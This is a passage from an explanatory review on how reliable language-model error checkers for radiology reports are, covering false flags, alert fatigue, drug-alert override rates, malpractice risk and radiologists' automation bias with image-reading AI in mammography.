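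The Kunming reports were in Chinese, and those in both studies by Kim and colleagues were in English. Chinese typists often enter characters by sound and can pick the wrong one, which may be easier to recognise with certainty than a doubtful choice of English word. But the emergency reports in the study by Shen and colleagues were also in Chinese, and false flags were common in that study. When Zhou and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 in both languages, it wrongly flagged 3 of 100 error-free reports in Chinese and 5 of 100 in English, a difference too small to mean much.

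The Kunming study and Kim and colleagues defined errors differently. In Kunming, flags for typing mistakes, misnumbered lines in the impression and misleading punctuation marks counted as correct. The radiologists there never looked at the images, and a contradiction between the findings and the impression was enough to count as an error. Kim and colleagues scored flags for typing errors as false, along with flags for any suspected error that they could not confirm on the images. For these reasons, they describe their PPV as a lower bound.

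Relabelling the typing errors would not by itself close the gap. None of the 30 false flags that the radiologists sampled from the three-pass version involved differences of spelling or format. Relabelling probably has a bigger effect on the correct flags. A hospital that counts typing and numbering mistakes has more errors to find, and Qwen3 was almost always right about them, which raises its average.

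How reviewers separate corrections from matters of taste has more influence on the result. If they had accepted every flag that replaced acceptable wording with a preferred term, a standard no radiologist should want, the three-pass checker's PPV would have been about 0.6 instead of 0.16.

Omissions cause a similar problem. Shen and colleagues counted seven flags as false but useful because they pointed to relevant details, such as a compressed nerve root or a narrowed spinal canal, that were in the findings but missing from the impression. Under the Kunming definition, such an omission is an error, so the same seven flags could have counted as correct.

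### When radiologists disagree about the error

Experts often disagree about individual reports, even with a written definition. The two Kunming radiologists had 18 and 21 years' experience and used the same list of error types. Before they discussed their differences, they agreed 79% on which reports contained an error, by a measure that ignores the many reports both considered clean. By the same measure, Qwen3 agreed 94% with their final verdict. This comparison makes the model look slightly better than it should, because each radiologist would also agree more with a verdict they had helped to reach. A flag that one radiologist would have accepted could easily have been a false alarm to the other.

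Sun and colleagues found more disagreement about some types of error than others. The table shows how many of the 50 flags of each type the radiologists confirmed.

| Type of error | Confirmed by both | Confirmed by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription, such as a misheard term | 42 | 48 |
| Left/right | 30 | 38 |
| Negation, such as a missing "no" | 12 | 31 |
| Interval change, such as "unchanged" in one section and "increased" in another | 15 | 46 |

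The two radiologists disagreed about interval changes in 31 of the 50 reports. Flags of this type could have seemed mostly right if one of them had used the checker, and mostly wrong if the other had.

The errors researchers plant are not always clear either. Before their main test, Sun and colleagues used GPT-4 to write reports with errors and had two experts check a sample. The experts confirmed 63 of 66 left/right errors but only 30 of 48 negation errors. In most of the unconfirmed cases, GPT-4 had left a finding out of the impression instead of contradicting it.

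Side errors can be much less ambiguous. In the study by Weng and colleagues, a second radiologist independently labelled 500 of the reports and disagreed with the first about only one. Agreement was easier because the task was narrow and any case that would have required looking at the images counted as error-free. In the study by Shen and colleagues, 12 radiologists searched for several kinds of error, and agreement between pairs ranged from a kappa of 0.02 to 0.66, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement.

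### Left/right checks on reports that cover several examinations

A narrow task does not guarantee a high PPV. At the hospitals where Weng and colleagues work, when a patient has knee, hip and chest X-rays together, one radiologist describes them all in a single report. Of the 10,000 real reports in the study, 7,000 covered more than one order. Side errors occurred in 1.47% of these, compared with 0.57% of reports on a single order. By the formula, the higher error rate should have made the flags more reliable.

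GPT-4o's flags were less reliable on reports that combined several orders. Its precision (PPV) was 99.7% on reports with a single order and 87.8% on combined ones. Both figures are high because the comparison included the artificial reports, half of which contained an error. Errors were rarer in the real reports, which also tended to cover more examinations, so some of the fall could come from the rarer errors. Weng and colleagues therefore adjusted for the source of the report and the part of the body in a regression. Each additional order still multiplied the odds that a GPT-4o flag was false by 1.79.

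Giving the language model less to decide reduced the number of false flags. In the combined method, GPT-4o only extracts the body parts and sides from the report and puts them into standard terms. An ordinary program then compares them with the order, using a list of what each examination can show. A knee X-ray, for instance, can include the tibia. On the 1,804 real reports, this method and GPT-4o alone each found 16 of the 18 errors. GPT-4o alone raised 57 false flags, while the combined method raised 7, so 70% of the combined method's flags were real errors.

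The main remaining cause of mistakes was radiologists deliberately comparing one side with the other. A version with hand-written rules and no language model raised only two false flags but found two fewer errors. Its rules were tailored to individual radiologists' writing habits, so someone would have to keep updating them as staff and habits changed.

### Flags in a working day

A PPV does not measure how often a checker would interrupt someone. If a radiologist signs 80 reports a day and those reports resemble the ones in each study, the daily numbers would be roughly as follows.

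| Checker and reports | PPV | Flags per day | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head CT | 0.05 | 15 | 1 | 14 or 15 |
| o3 with a single prompt, mixed reports | 0.06 | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| o3 in the three-pass method, mixed reports | 0.16 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, emergency drafts | 0.57 | 21 | 12 | 9 |
| Qwen3, Kunming | 0.90 | 4 | 3 or 4 | Fewer than 1 |
| GPT-4 and Llama 3 in agreement, chest X-ray | 0.50–0.82 | 1 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |
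| GPT-4o, left/right errors only | 0.22 | 3 | Fewer than 1 | 2 or 3 |
| Rules with GPT-4o, left/right errors only | 0.70 | 1 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |

With a single o3 prompt, a radiologist would see about 70 false flags and about five correct ones in a five-day week. With the Kunming checker, they would see one false flag every two or three days. Most of the emergency checker's flags are correct, but it flags a quarter of all reports, so it still produces more false flags each day than the three-pass method.

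Researchers produced all of these figures by running the checkers on stored reports and having experts judge the flags afterwards. None comes from flags that radiologists received during their normal work. The pop-up checker in Wuhan is in daily use, but Pan and colleagues measured its 88% precision on a sample of 1,000 reports with 506 errors.

The same software would also have a different PPV for each person who used it. If only 0.5% of a careful radiologist's reports contained an error, about half of the Kunming checker's flags would be false, compared with one in ten across the whole hospital. This radiologist would see fewer than one flag a day. A careless colleague would see almost the same number of false flags, but more correct ones.

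## Whether radiologists ignore correct warnings

An override rate alone doesn't show whether radiologists ignore correct warnings. When Kim and colleagues tested a single o3 prompt, only about 6% of its flags were correct. A radiologist who overrides 94 of every 100 such flags may be using the checker as intended and dismissing only the false alarms. Another radiologist could have the same override rate after closing nearly every flag unread and acting on six at random. That radiologist would probably miss all six real errors and might change six correct reports.

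Someone has to judge whether each flag was correct to tell whether the radiologist was right to dismiss it. Dismissing a false flag is an *appropriate override*, and dismissing a correct one is an *inappropriate override*. Studies of drug alerts usually report inappropriate overrides as a share of all overrides, which can look reassuringly low when most warnings are false. If a radiologist dismisses all 100 flags in the example, 94% of the overrides are appropriate, yet every correctly flagged error stays in its report. A better measure is the share of correct flags that the radiologist dismisses, which here is 100%.

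Alert fatigue also implies a change over time. If a radiologist dismisses a third of the correct flags in the first week and still a third a year later, they may be rushed or unconvinced, but the false flags in between have not made things worse. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of computer alerts for doctors. Only one had a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from a baseline, after allowing for other causes. Hardly any research on alerts meets that standard, so most of the evidence on fatigue is indirect.

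### Alarms in the laboratory

Psychologists call the weakening response to false alarms the cry-wolf effect. In the 1980s Shlomo Breznitz warned volunteers of an electric shock, called it off, and found that they reacted with less fear to the next warning. James Bliss and colleagues later gave people alarms of varying reliability while they worked on another task. Most people's response rate was about equal to the share of alarms that were true, a pattern called probability matching.

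Probability matching would be a poor way to use a report checker. Only 14 of the three-pass checker's 88 flags were correct, so a radiologist who matched that rate would act on about 14 flags. If they chose those flags without reading them, only about two would be correct, and about 12 of the 14 errors the checker had found would stay in the reports. But a radiologist who reads a flag can check the flagged sentence, which gives them more information than people have in many alarm experiments. The main danger for report checking is that radiologists will close flags without reading them.

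Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is acting on a flag, from reliance, which is trusting that an unflagged report is correct. In theory, compliance should depend only on how often flags are correct, and reliance only on how often unflagged reports are free of errors. False flags should then make radiologists slower to act on the next flag but should not affect their trust in unflagged reports.

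In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had students do a tracking task while monitoring a system for faults with an automated aid. When the aid tended to miss faults, the students relied less on its silence as a sign that all was well, but their response to its alarms hardly changed. When it tended to raise false alarms, they responded less to its alarms and also trusted its silence less. False alarms hurt their overall performance more than misses did. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler varied both kinds of reliability in a visual search task and found the same asymmetry.

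For report checking, this suggests that false flags could limit complacency, though at the price of wasted time and some ignored correct flags.

### The 70% threshold

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated in 2007, from 20 earlier studies, that people do worse with an automated aid than without one when the aid is less than about 70% reliable. This estimate does not establish that at least 70% of a checker's flags should be correct.

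But in such experiments, an aid's reliability generally means how often it is right, whether it raises an alarm or stays silent. By that measure, almost any report checker counts as reliable, and a program that never raised a flag would be right more often than either GPT-4 or the three-pass checker. GPT-4 was right about most of the head CT reports, although nearly all of its flags were false. The three-pass checker was right about more than 90% of reports, as far as anyone can tell without knowing which errors it missed.

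If the threshold applied to the PPV, the Kunming checker would pass easily, and the combination of rules and GPT-4o for left/right errors would just reach it. The emergency checker would fail, because only 57% of its flags were correct. But in the working-day example its flags caught 12 real errors a day, and each flag took a few seconds to check. Someone who has to abandon another task to investigate an alarm needs a much more reliable aid than someone who has to reread one sentence.

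People also don't stop using an aid when its reliability drops below the 70% threshold. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, compared four groups who flew simulated drones while watching for mechanical faults. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were 60% reliable, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses. The researchers tracked where participants looked, and the results were consistent with the distinction between compliance and reliance. The 60% reliable aids therefore still changed how people divided their attention, so there is no sharp cutoff in reliability below which people ignore warnings.

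### How often doctors override drug alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, high doses and harmful drug interactions. Many of these alerts interrupt the doctor, much as a pop-up would when a radiologist signs off a report, and hospitals have for years recorded how doctors respond.

Doctors override most drug-drug interaction alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found an override rate of 90%, with a confidence interval from 85% to 95%. The rate was high even where hospitals had cut the number of alerts substantially. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, included 44 studies and found a lower pooled rate of 80%, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%.

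The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3% to over 90% in the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, which is too wide a range for an average to mean much. The share depends on the alerts, the patients and how strictly the reviewers judged. The table shows four cases in which researchers looked at both the override rate and the reasons for the overrides.

| Setting and type of alert | Alerts overridden | Reviewers' verdict on the overrides |
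|---|---|---|
| Primary care, drug interactions | 60% | 68% appropriate |
| Hospital inpatients, several types | 73% | About 60% appropriate |
| Intensive care, several types | 88.5% | 82% appropriate |
| Teaching hospital, very severe interactions | 88% | Pharmacists advised a change in 3% of those they reviewed |

The primary-care figures come from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which covers 24,849 alerts at practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had screened out unimportant alerts, which may be why doctors accepted 40%. Reviewers judged 496 overrides by the 62 doctors and other prescribers who overrode alerts most often. Even in this group, about two-thirds of the overrides were appropriate. The inappropriate ones included drug combinations that could cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure or damage the heart.

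The last two rows have nearly the same override rate but very different verdicts, partly because the studies judged overrides differently. The intensive-care reviewers applied written criteria to each override, whereas *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* measured whether a pharmacist recommended something else. The alerts also differed. At the teaching hospital, one combination of two blood thinners accounted for half of all the very severe alerts, so a doctor could learn to recognise and dismiss a large share of them at a glance.

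The inpatient figures allow an estimate of the share of correct warnings that doctors ignored, which none of these verdicts gives directly. Of every 100 alerts, doctors accepted 27 and overrode 73, and about 29 of those overrides were inappropriate. If all 27 accepted alerts were justified, there were 56 justified alerts in total, and doctors dismissed about half of them. If some of the accepted alerts were unjustified, the share dismissed was higher. The same calculation for the teaching hospital gives about a fifth, if the overrides that pharmacists reviewed were typical.

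So doctors ignore many justified drug alerts. It is harder to say whether fatigue is the reason, because they treat different types of alert differently, which they would not do if they had stopped reading alerts altogether. In the inpatient study, 98% of overrides of duplicate-drug alerts were appropriate, but only 2% of overrides were appropriate when the alert suggested another drug because of the patient's kidney function. In intensive care, clinicians overrode 97% of dose alerts and 92% of interaction alerts, but only 2% of alerts about drugs that older patients should not take.

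Ray and colleagues also argue that similar override rates for every type of alert would suggest fatigue, while large differences may mean that doctors misjudge a particular kind of risk or that the alert for it is unclear. Cutting alerts would help with fatigue. If doctors have misunderstood the risk, a clearer alert would help more, and removing alerts could cause them to miss real hazards.

Inappropriate overrides can hurt patients. In the intensive-care study, reviewers found definite or possible harm from the drug after 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. They rated nearly all of the 56 events as only possible harm, because the patients were already very ill and something else could have caused the symptoms.

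A radiologist responding to a flag has an easier decision than a doctor responding to a drug alert. The doctor may accept that two drugs interact but decide that the benefit outweighs the risk, and the most common reason doctors enter for overriding an alert is that they will monitor the patient. A radiologist who notices that a report names the wrong side of the body has no reason to leave the error in. Override rates for drug alerts are therefore a poor guide to how often radiologists will override report checkers. As with drug alerts, though, experienced radiologists can dismiss a justified warning when it arrives among many unjustified ones.

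### Whether more warnings make the response worse

The most detailed test is *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), in which Ancker, Edwards and colleagues analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. These clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders (about vaccines or cancer screening, for example) and 326,000 drug alerts. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year. At the three-pass checker's rate of seven flags a day, a radiologist would see about 1,500 in a year of 220 working days.

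Ancker and colleagues compared two explanations for high override rates. The first is overload, where clinicians get too many warnings and have too little time to pick out those that matter. The second is desensitisation, where people respond well to a new warning but gradually stop noticing it. A hospital could reduce overload by removing useless warnings, and desensitisation by changing how the warnings look.

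The results fit overload better. Clinicians who received more reminders per visit than the median accepted 16% of them, while those who received fewer accepted 27%. After adjustment for other factors, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood of accepting any reminder. About a quarter of the reminders had already appeared for the same patient and the same clinician within the year, and acceptance fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeated reminders. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

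Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitisation. Only six new reminders had enough data to follow over time, and just one, about flu vaccination, showed an early peak and then a decline. They think the season explains this pattern, because by late winter many patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

The researchers could not judge more than a million alerts by hand, so they treated repetition as a sign that an alert was uninformative. This is an important limitation. If a patient has already refused a vaccine twice, for example, a clinician may be right to dismiss the third reminder. The fall in acceptance therefore shows that clinicians respond less when they receive more warnings, but they were probably right to dismiss some of them. The drug alerts are even weaker evidence, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and acceptance could hardly fall further.

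Other studies that Ancker and colleagues cite had mixed results. When a hospital used alerts to recruit patients for a clinical trial, the response rate to the alerts fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. After another hospital removed irrelevant alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. But an influential review found no relation between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode.

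A study of alerts for warfarin, a blood thinner, addresses correct warnings more directly because expert reviewers judged whether overrides were appropriate. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of less important alerts shown at the same time. This supports the idea that people are more likely to dismiss a serious warning when trivial ones appear on the same screen, whether or not repeated alerts also have an effect over months. In report checking, the equivalent would be a pop-up that lists four wording issues above a serious error, such as "left" written for "right".

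In Ancker's data, clinicians who had overridden a reminder once overrode 88% of its later appearances for the same patient, compared with 52% when they had accepted it the first time. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. PowerScribe One can show the same discrepancy twice within minutes, first as an underline and then in a pop-up. A radiologist who has dismissed the underline as harmless is likely to dismiss the pop-up too, so the second warning may not correct a hasty first judgment.

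Experience may also affect how often radiologists act on warnings. Nurse practitioners were over four times as likely as doctors to accept a drug alert, and Ancker and colleagues suggest this could be partly because they have less training in pharmacology. By the same logic, residents might act on more flags than attendings. They would then ignore fewer errors but also change more correct sentences because of false flags.

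Timing affects how clinicians respond even to useful warnings. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said of alerts that appear when a patient's record is opened, "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal". Interviewees said they usually dismissed such alerts quickly. Some also reported less fatigue from alerts so poor that they had stopped relying on them. A survey that asked radiologists whether a checker tired them could therefore miss those who had stopped relying on it.

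### AI results that radiologists never opened

Radiology has one large study of correct warnings that went unheeded, although the AI in it read images rather than reports. Between March 2020 and September 2022, radiologists in one health system interpreted 111,674 urgent CT scans alongside Aidoc, a commercial program that looked for bleeding in the skull, blood clots in the lungs and neck fractures. *Cross-Check QA* (Chekmeyan, Baccei and Garwood, 2023) describes how the health system caught cases in which the radiologist had unknowingly disagreed with the AI.

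The workflow had these steps:

1. The AI marked a scan as probably positive, which happened 12,412 times.
2. The radiologist reported the scan as negative. Language-processing software extracted this from the text of the report.
3. The system checked whether the radiologist had opened the AI's output.
4. If nobody had opened it, a quality team received an email and arranged a second review.

There were 46 such cases, 0.4% of the scans that the AI had marked positive. The AI was right in 26 of them. In 85% of the cases the department added a correction to the report, and documented telling the patient's doctors, within 24 hours of signing.

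More than half of the AI's unopened results revealed a missed diagnosis, so they were worth opening. But there were only 26 such diagnoses in two and a half years, fewer than one a month. Even if only half of the AI's 12,412 positive results were correct, these 26 would be about 0.4% of the correct ones. On this evidence, radiologists rarely overlooked a correct result simply because they had not opened it.

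The number of correct warnings that radiologists ignored could still be much higher. The study did not count inappropriate overrides in the ordinary sense, where a radiologist opens the AI's output, looks at the marked spot and wrongly decides it is nothing. It is also unclear why the 46 results stayed unopened. Radiologists may have lost interest after earlier false alarms, or they may have finished their reports before the AI finished its analysis.

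Radiologists also look for bleeding themselves, so they find most of what the AI finds even if they never open its results. When a report checker flags a wrong side, though, the radiologist has usually already read the sentence and missed the error. If they ignore the flag, the error may stay in the report. The low figure from CT scans may therefore be too optimistic for report checkers.

### What is known about flags on reports

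No published study appears to report how often radiologists override flags from a language-model report checker, or how many correct flags they dismiss.

Older checkers look for errors in the side of the body or the patient's sex. In 2015 Minn and colleagues described a system that notified radiologists of such errors, and a team at Yonsei University in Seoul described a warning that appeared before the radiologist saved the report. If errors become rarer after such a warning is introduced, radiologists must be heeding some of the flags. But the drop doesn't show how many correct flags they dismiss, because errors that the software missed look the same in the final reports as errors that radiologists refused to correct.

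Radiologists had good reason to dismiss flags from some of these tools. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, describes a test of a commercial program that checks reports for left/right errors. In 898 reports that the program had flagged, only 36% of the flags were correct, so a radiologist who judged every flag correctly would have dismissed nearly two-thirds of them. A newer tool based on generative AI classified 97% of the same kind of cases correctly from the text alone, and 98% when it could also consult the images.

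Pan and colleagues' study of the Wuhan checker comes closest to answering this question. It does not give an override rate, but its figures allow a rough estimate if the error counts come from running the software on the reports after any corrections. An error that the software still found in a final report would then be one that it had flagged and the radiologist had left uncorrected.

If the error rate had stayed at 4.19%, as it was before the checker was introduced, the checker would have flagged about 36,500 of the 873,030 reports in the second period. It flagged errors in 7,408 final reports, so radiologists would have overridden about a fifth of the flags. About 12% of all flags were false. If radiologists overrode all of those, they would also have overridden about one in ten correct flags.

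This estimate assumes that radiologists made as many errors in their drafts as before, but several of them told Pan and colleagues that the warnings had made them more careful. If errors in the drafts had halved, the checker would have raised half as many flags, and the 7,408 remaining errors would mean that radiologists ignored about a third of the correct ones. If the software counted errors when the radiologist first submitted the report, before any response to the pop-up, the figures would show that radiologists had learned to make fewer mistakes, but not how often they ignored warnings.

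Some kinds of error also fell much more than others.

| Type of error | Rate before | Rate after | Share that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 4.13% | 0.87% | 21% |
| Wrong unit | 0.02% | 0.01% | 28% |
| Wrong sex | 0.04% | 0.01% | 31% |
| Wrong side | 0.06% | 0.02% | 38% |
| Wrong type of scan | 0.18% | 0.09% | 50% |
| Wrong for the patient's age | 0.04% | 0.02% | 62% |

The last column uses the full counts because the published rates are rounded. If remaining errors are mostly overridden flags, radiologists corrected spelling mistakes far more readily than apparent errors of side or age. It is more likely that the side and age flags were false more often than that radiologists cared more about spelling than about the wrong side. For instance, the software treats adenoids as a term linked to age, and such a rule could flag a correct report about an adult. Without a precision figure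 for each type of error, there is no way to check this.

The average error rate over the 16 months of the second period was a fifth of the earlier rate, so radiologists can't have begun to ignore the checker entirely within the first few weeks. A slow decline in their attention to its warnings would be harder to see in an average. The Wuhan hospital could look for one with data it probably already has, by counting how many flags the software raised each month and how many of them radiologists acted on, then checking a sample of the rest to see how many were correct.

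### The legal risk of ignoring a warning

Radiologists also have a reason to act on flags they believe are false. A dismissed flag can leave a record, and if the flag was right and the patient comes to harm, a lawyer can show that the radiologist ignored a warning.

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and colleagues tested how jurors might judge a radiologist who misses something AI caught. They gave 1,334 American adults a written case in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and varied what the AI had found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports Bernstein's conclusion that missing an abnormality could be worse for a radiologist if AI had correctly found it than if no AI had been used.

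AZmed, which sells AI for radiology, reports the size of the effect in its article *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of each case. For the brain bleed, 72.9% of participants considered the radiologist liable when the AI had found it, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. For the lung cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%.

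Fewer participants held the radiologist liable for missing the brain bleed when they were told that half of the AI's positive findings were false. The share was 48.8%, about the same as when the AI had also missed the bleed. Many report checkers have a PPV below 50%. A radiologist who dismissed a correct flag from a checker with a PPV of 6% might therefore have a reasonable defence, provided the hospital had measured the PPV and the jury heard about it.

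How the radiologist worked with the AI also affected mock jurors' judgments. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up by the same team, again about a missed brain bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that the researchers divided nearly 300 mock jurors into two groups. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reviewing the scan only once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice, although the conclusion was wrong in both cases. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal's news site, notes that the experiment cannot predict the outcomes of real trials.

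None of these experiments measured what radiologists do, and none involved an error in the text of a report. Jurors might judge a radiologist more harshly for reporting the wrong side than for missing a subtle bleed, since anyone can see that "left" should have been "right". But they might be more lenient if the error seemed to be a slip of the tongue.

Fear of a lawsuit could still change how radiologists respond to flags. If a flag only suggests another term, accepting it takes a few seconds and seldom hurts the patient. If a flag wrongly marks the correct knee as an error, a radiologist who gives in to be safe introduces an error into the report. A low override rate would then be as hard to interpret as a high one, because radiologists would accept some flags out of caution rather than agreement. To tell the two apart, a hospital would have to check the reports that radiologists changed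 after a flag as well as those they left alone.

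## Whether radiologists defer too much to AI when reading images

Since the late 1990s, radiologists have used software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, so researchers know far more about deference to image-reading AI than about deference to report checkers. In experiments, radiologists are much less accurate when the software is wrong. In ordinary use, its average effect has ranged from slight harm to clear benefit, because the software is usually right.

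Radiologists show both kinds of automation bias when reading images with AI. They act on false marks (commission errors) and miss abnormalities the software left unmarked (omission errors).

### How attention links the two errors

Psychologists used to study complacency as a problem of attention and automation bias as a problem of decision-making. Parasuraman and Manzey combined the two in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. On their account, a person who is busy and trusts the machine moves some attention from the raw evidence to other work. Nothing goes wrong while the machine is right, so the person checks a little less with each case. When the machine fails, the person either hasn't looked at the evidence that would reveal the failure or has looked without taking it in. They then make an omission error if the machine gave no alert, or a commission error if it gave wrong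 advice. After noticing a failure, people check more carefully for a while.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency mainly where several tasks compete for attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

In 2009, Alberdi, a researcher at City University in London, doubted that complacency explains as much as people assume. A radiologist may look hard at a doubtful shadow and then take the software's failure to mark it as evidence that it is harmless. Telling the radiologist to concentrate would not change this, because it is a judgment under uncertainty rather than a lapse of attention.

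### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Alberdi's doubts began with his own follow-up to a British trial of computer-aided detection (CAD), the older kind of marking software. The trial tested the software with 50 people who read screening mammograms. The program, R2 ImageChecker, had found around 90% of cancers in earlier evaluations but placed about two marks on every patient's set of images. On average, it made the readers neither better nor worse. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined what happened when the program missed a cancer, which it had done in only about 16 of the trial's cases.

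The researchers put together 60 new cases, 30 of them cancers. The program had correctly marked 10 of the cancers, marked only the wrong places in 11, and marked nothing in 9. Twenty readers from the trial went through the cases with the program's marks. They knew the program but did not know it would do so badly this time, and they were told to look at the films before the marks. They recalled only 52% of the women with cancer for further tests, so the researchers gave the same films without marks to 19 other readers, who recalled 68%.

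| Type of case | Correct decisions with marks available | Correct decisions without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, some marks | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The gap between readers with and without the program is largest, at 25 percentage points, for the cancers the program left unmarked. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram, but leaving them out narrows the gap only slightly. Readers with the program then got 33% of the unmarked cancers right, against 54% for readers without it.

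The comparison is weakened by the lack of random assignment, which was impossible because the researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The first group also did nine points worse on the correctly marked cancers, where the program should have helped. That difference could be chance, but it could also mean that these readers were less inclined to recall patients in general. Subtracting it would leave an effect of about 16 points. But the first group was not obviously weaker, since 12 of its 20 readers were radiologists, compared with 6 of 19 in the second.

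The last row of the table supports Alberdi's later argument. Readers with the program recalled 6% of the healthy women whose films had no marks, and readers without it recalled 12%. The recall rate for unmarked cases fell by about half whether or not the woman had cancer, as one would expect if readers took the absence of marks as evidence of health. Their experience gave them reason to do so, because the unmarked cases in each set of 60 in the original trial included only one or two women with cancer and six to eleven healthy women. The new set had 9 women with cancer and 18 healthy women among its unmarked cases.

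Few readers seem to have noticed the change. Only ten returned the questionnaire afterwards, but the program looked better to five of them because it was missing more. They thought its marks were more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

Alberdi and colleagues could not tell whether readers had failed to look at the unmarked cancers or had looked and dismissed them. A study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 helps answer this question because the researchers tracked readers' eyes. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that they used 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI had missed a cancer and 14 on which it had raised a false alarm. According to AuntMinnie, the median reader's sensitivity for the cancers the AI missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it. That is a fall from about ten of the 14 cancers to five or six. With AI, readers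 also looked at these cases less often and for less time, so at least part of the loss came from reduced attention.

### Wrong advice about what the image shows

The best-known experiment on commission errors is the one that Thomas Dratsch led in 2023. He and his colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, which rates how suspicious the breast looks and guides what happens next. A supposed AI system suggested a category each time. RSNA describes the first ten mammograms as a training set, in which every suggestion was correct. Of the 40 suggestions that followed, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, gives the results by experience:

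| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got most of these mammograms wrong. But both columns describe readings with a suggestion on the screen, so the table doesn't show how they would have rated the same 12 mammograms without one. The system was also a simulation. Ten correct answers in a row gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and they had little time to learn that it would then be wrong three times in ten.

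A newer experiment used subtler errors. Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations unaided, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced it. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's categories by one step, a change small enough to be plausible. The radiologists often followed the altered advice, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

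In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents, the researchers counted automation bias whenever a resident's answer matched the AI's incorrect one. This count includes any residents who would have made the same mistake without the AI, so agreement alone does not prove that the AI's suggestion caused the mistake.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery. On some scans, the AI had marked harmless variations in the vessels as aneurysms. Inexperienced radiologists rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in 7 with the false marks. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced radiologists and stayed at 19 for very experienced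 ones.

Experience protected radiologists completely in one experiment and only partly in the other. Chance may explain some of the difference, since there were so few readers. The type of advice may also matter. A mark on an artery shows the radiologist where to look, and an expert can follow the vessel through the neighbouring slices and see that it is normal. A BI-RADS category is an overall judgment, so a radiologist can't decide whether it should be a 3 or a 4 by checking a single place on the mammogram.

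An explanation from the AI does not necessarily make its predictions easier to check. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 61.7% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI model. When they also saw explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, and the difference from 61.7% could be due to chance, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

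### Mammography in ordinary practice

Experimenters usually set a high failure rate for the machine. Two large American studies tracked the results when clinics used CAD on ordinary patients.

Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced computer-aided detection during that time. Their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which means about 30 more needless recalls for every 1,000 healthy women, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The number of cancers found hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the increase could have been due to chance.

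Those extra recalls look like commission errors, yet radiologists must have rejected nearly all of the false marks. At two marks per patient, 1,000 screenings would produce about 2,000 marks, almost all of them false. Thirty extra recalls would mean that about one false mark in 70 led to a needless recall. With so many false marks, recalls can rise noticeably even if radiologists seldom follow them.

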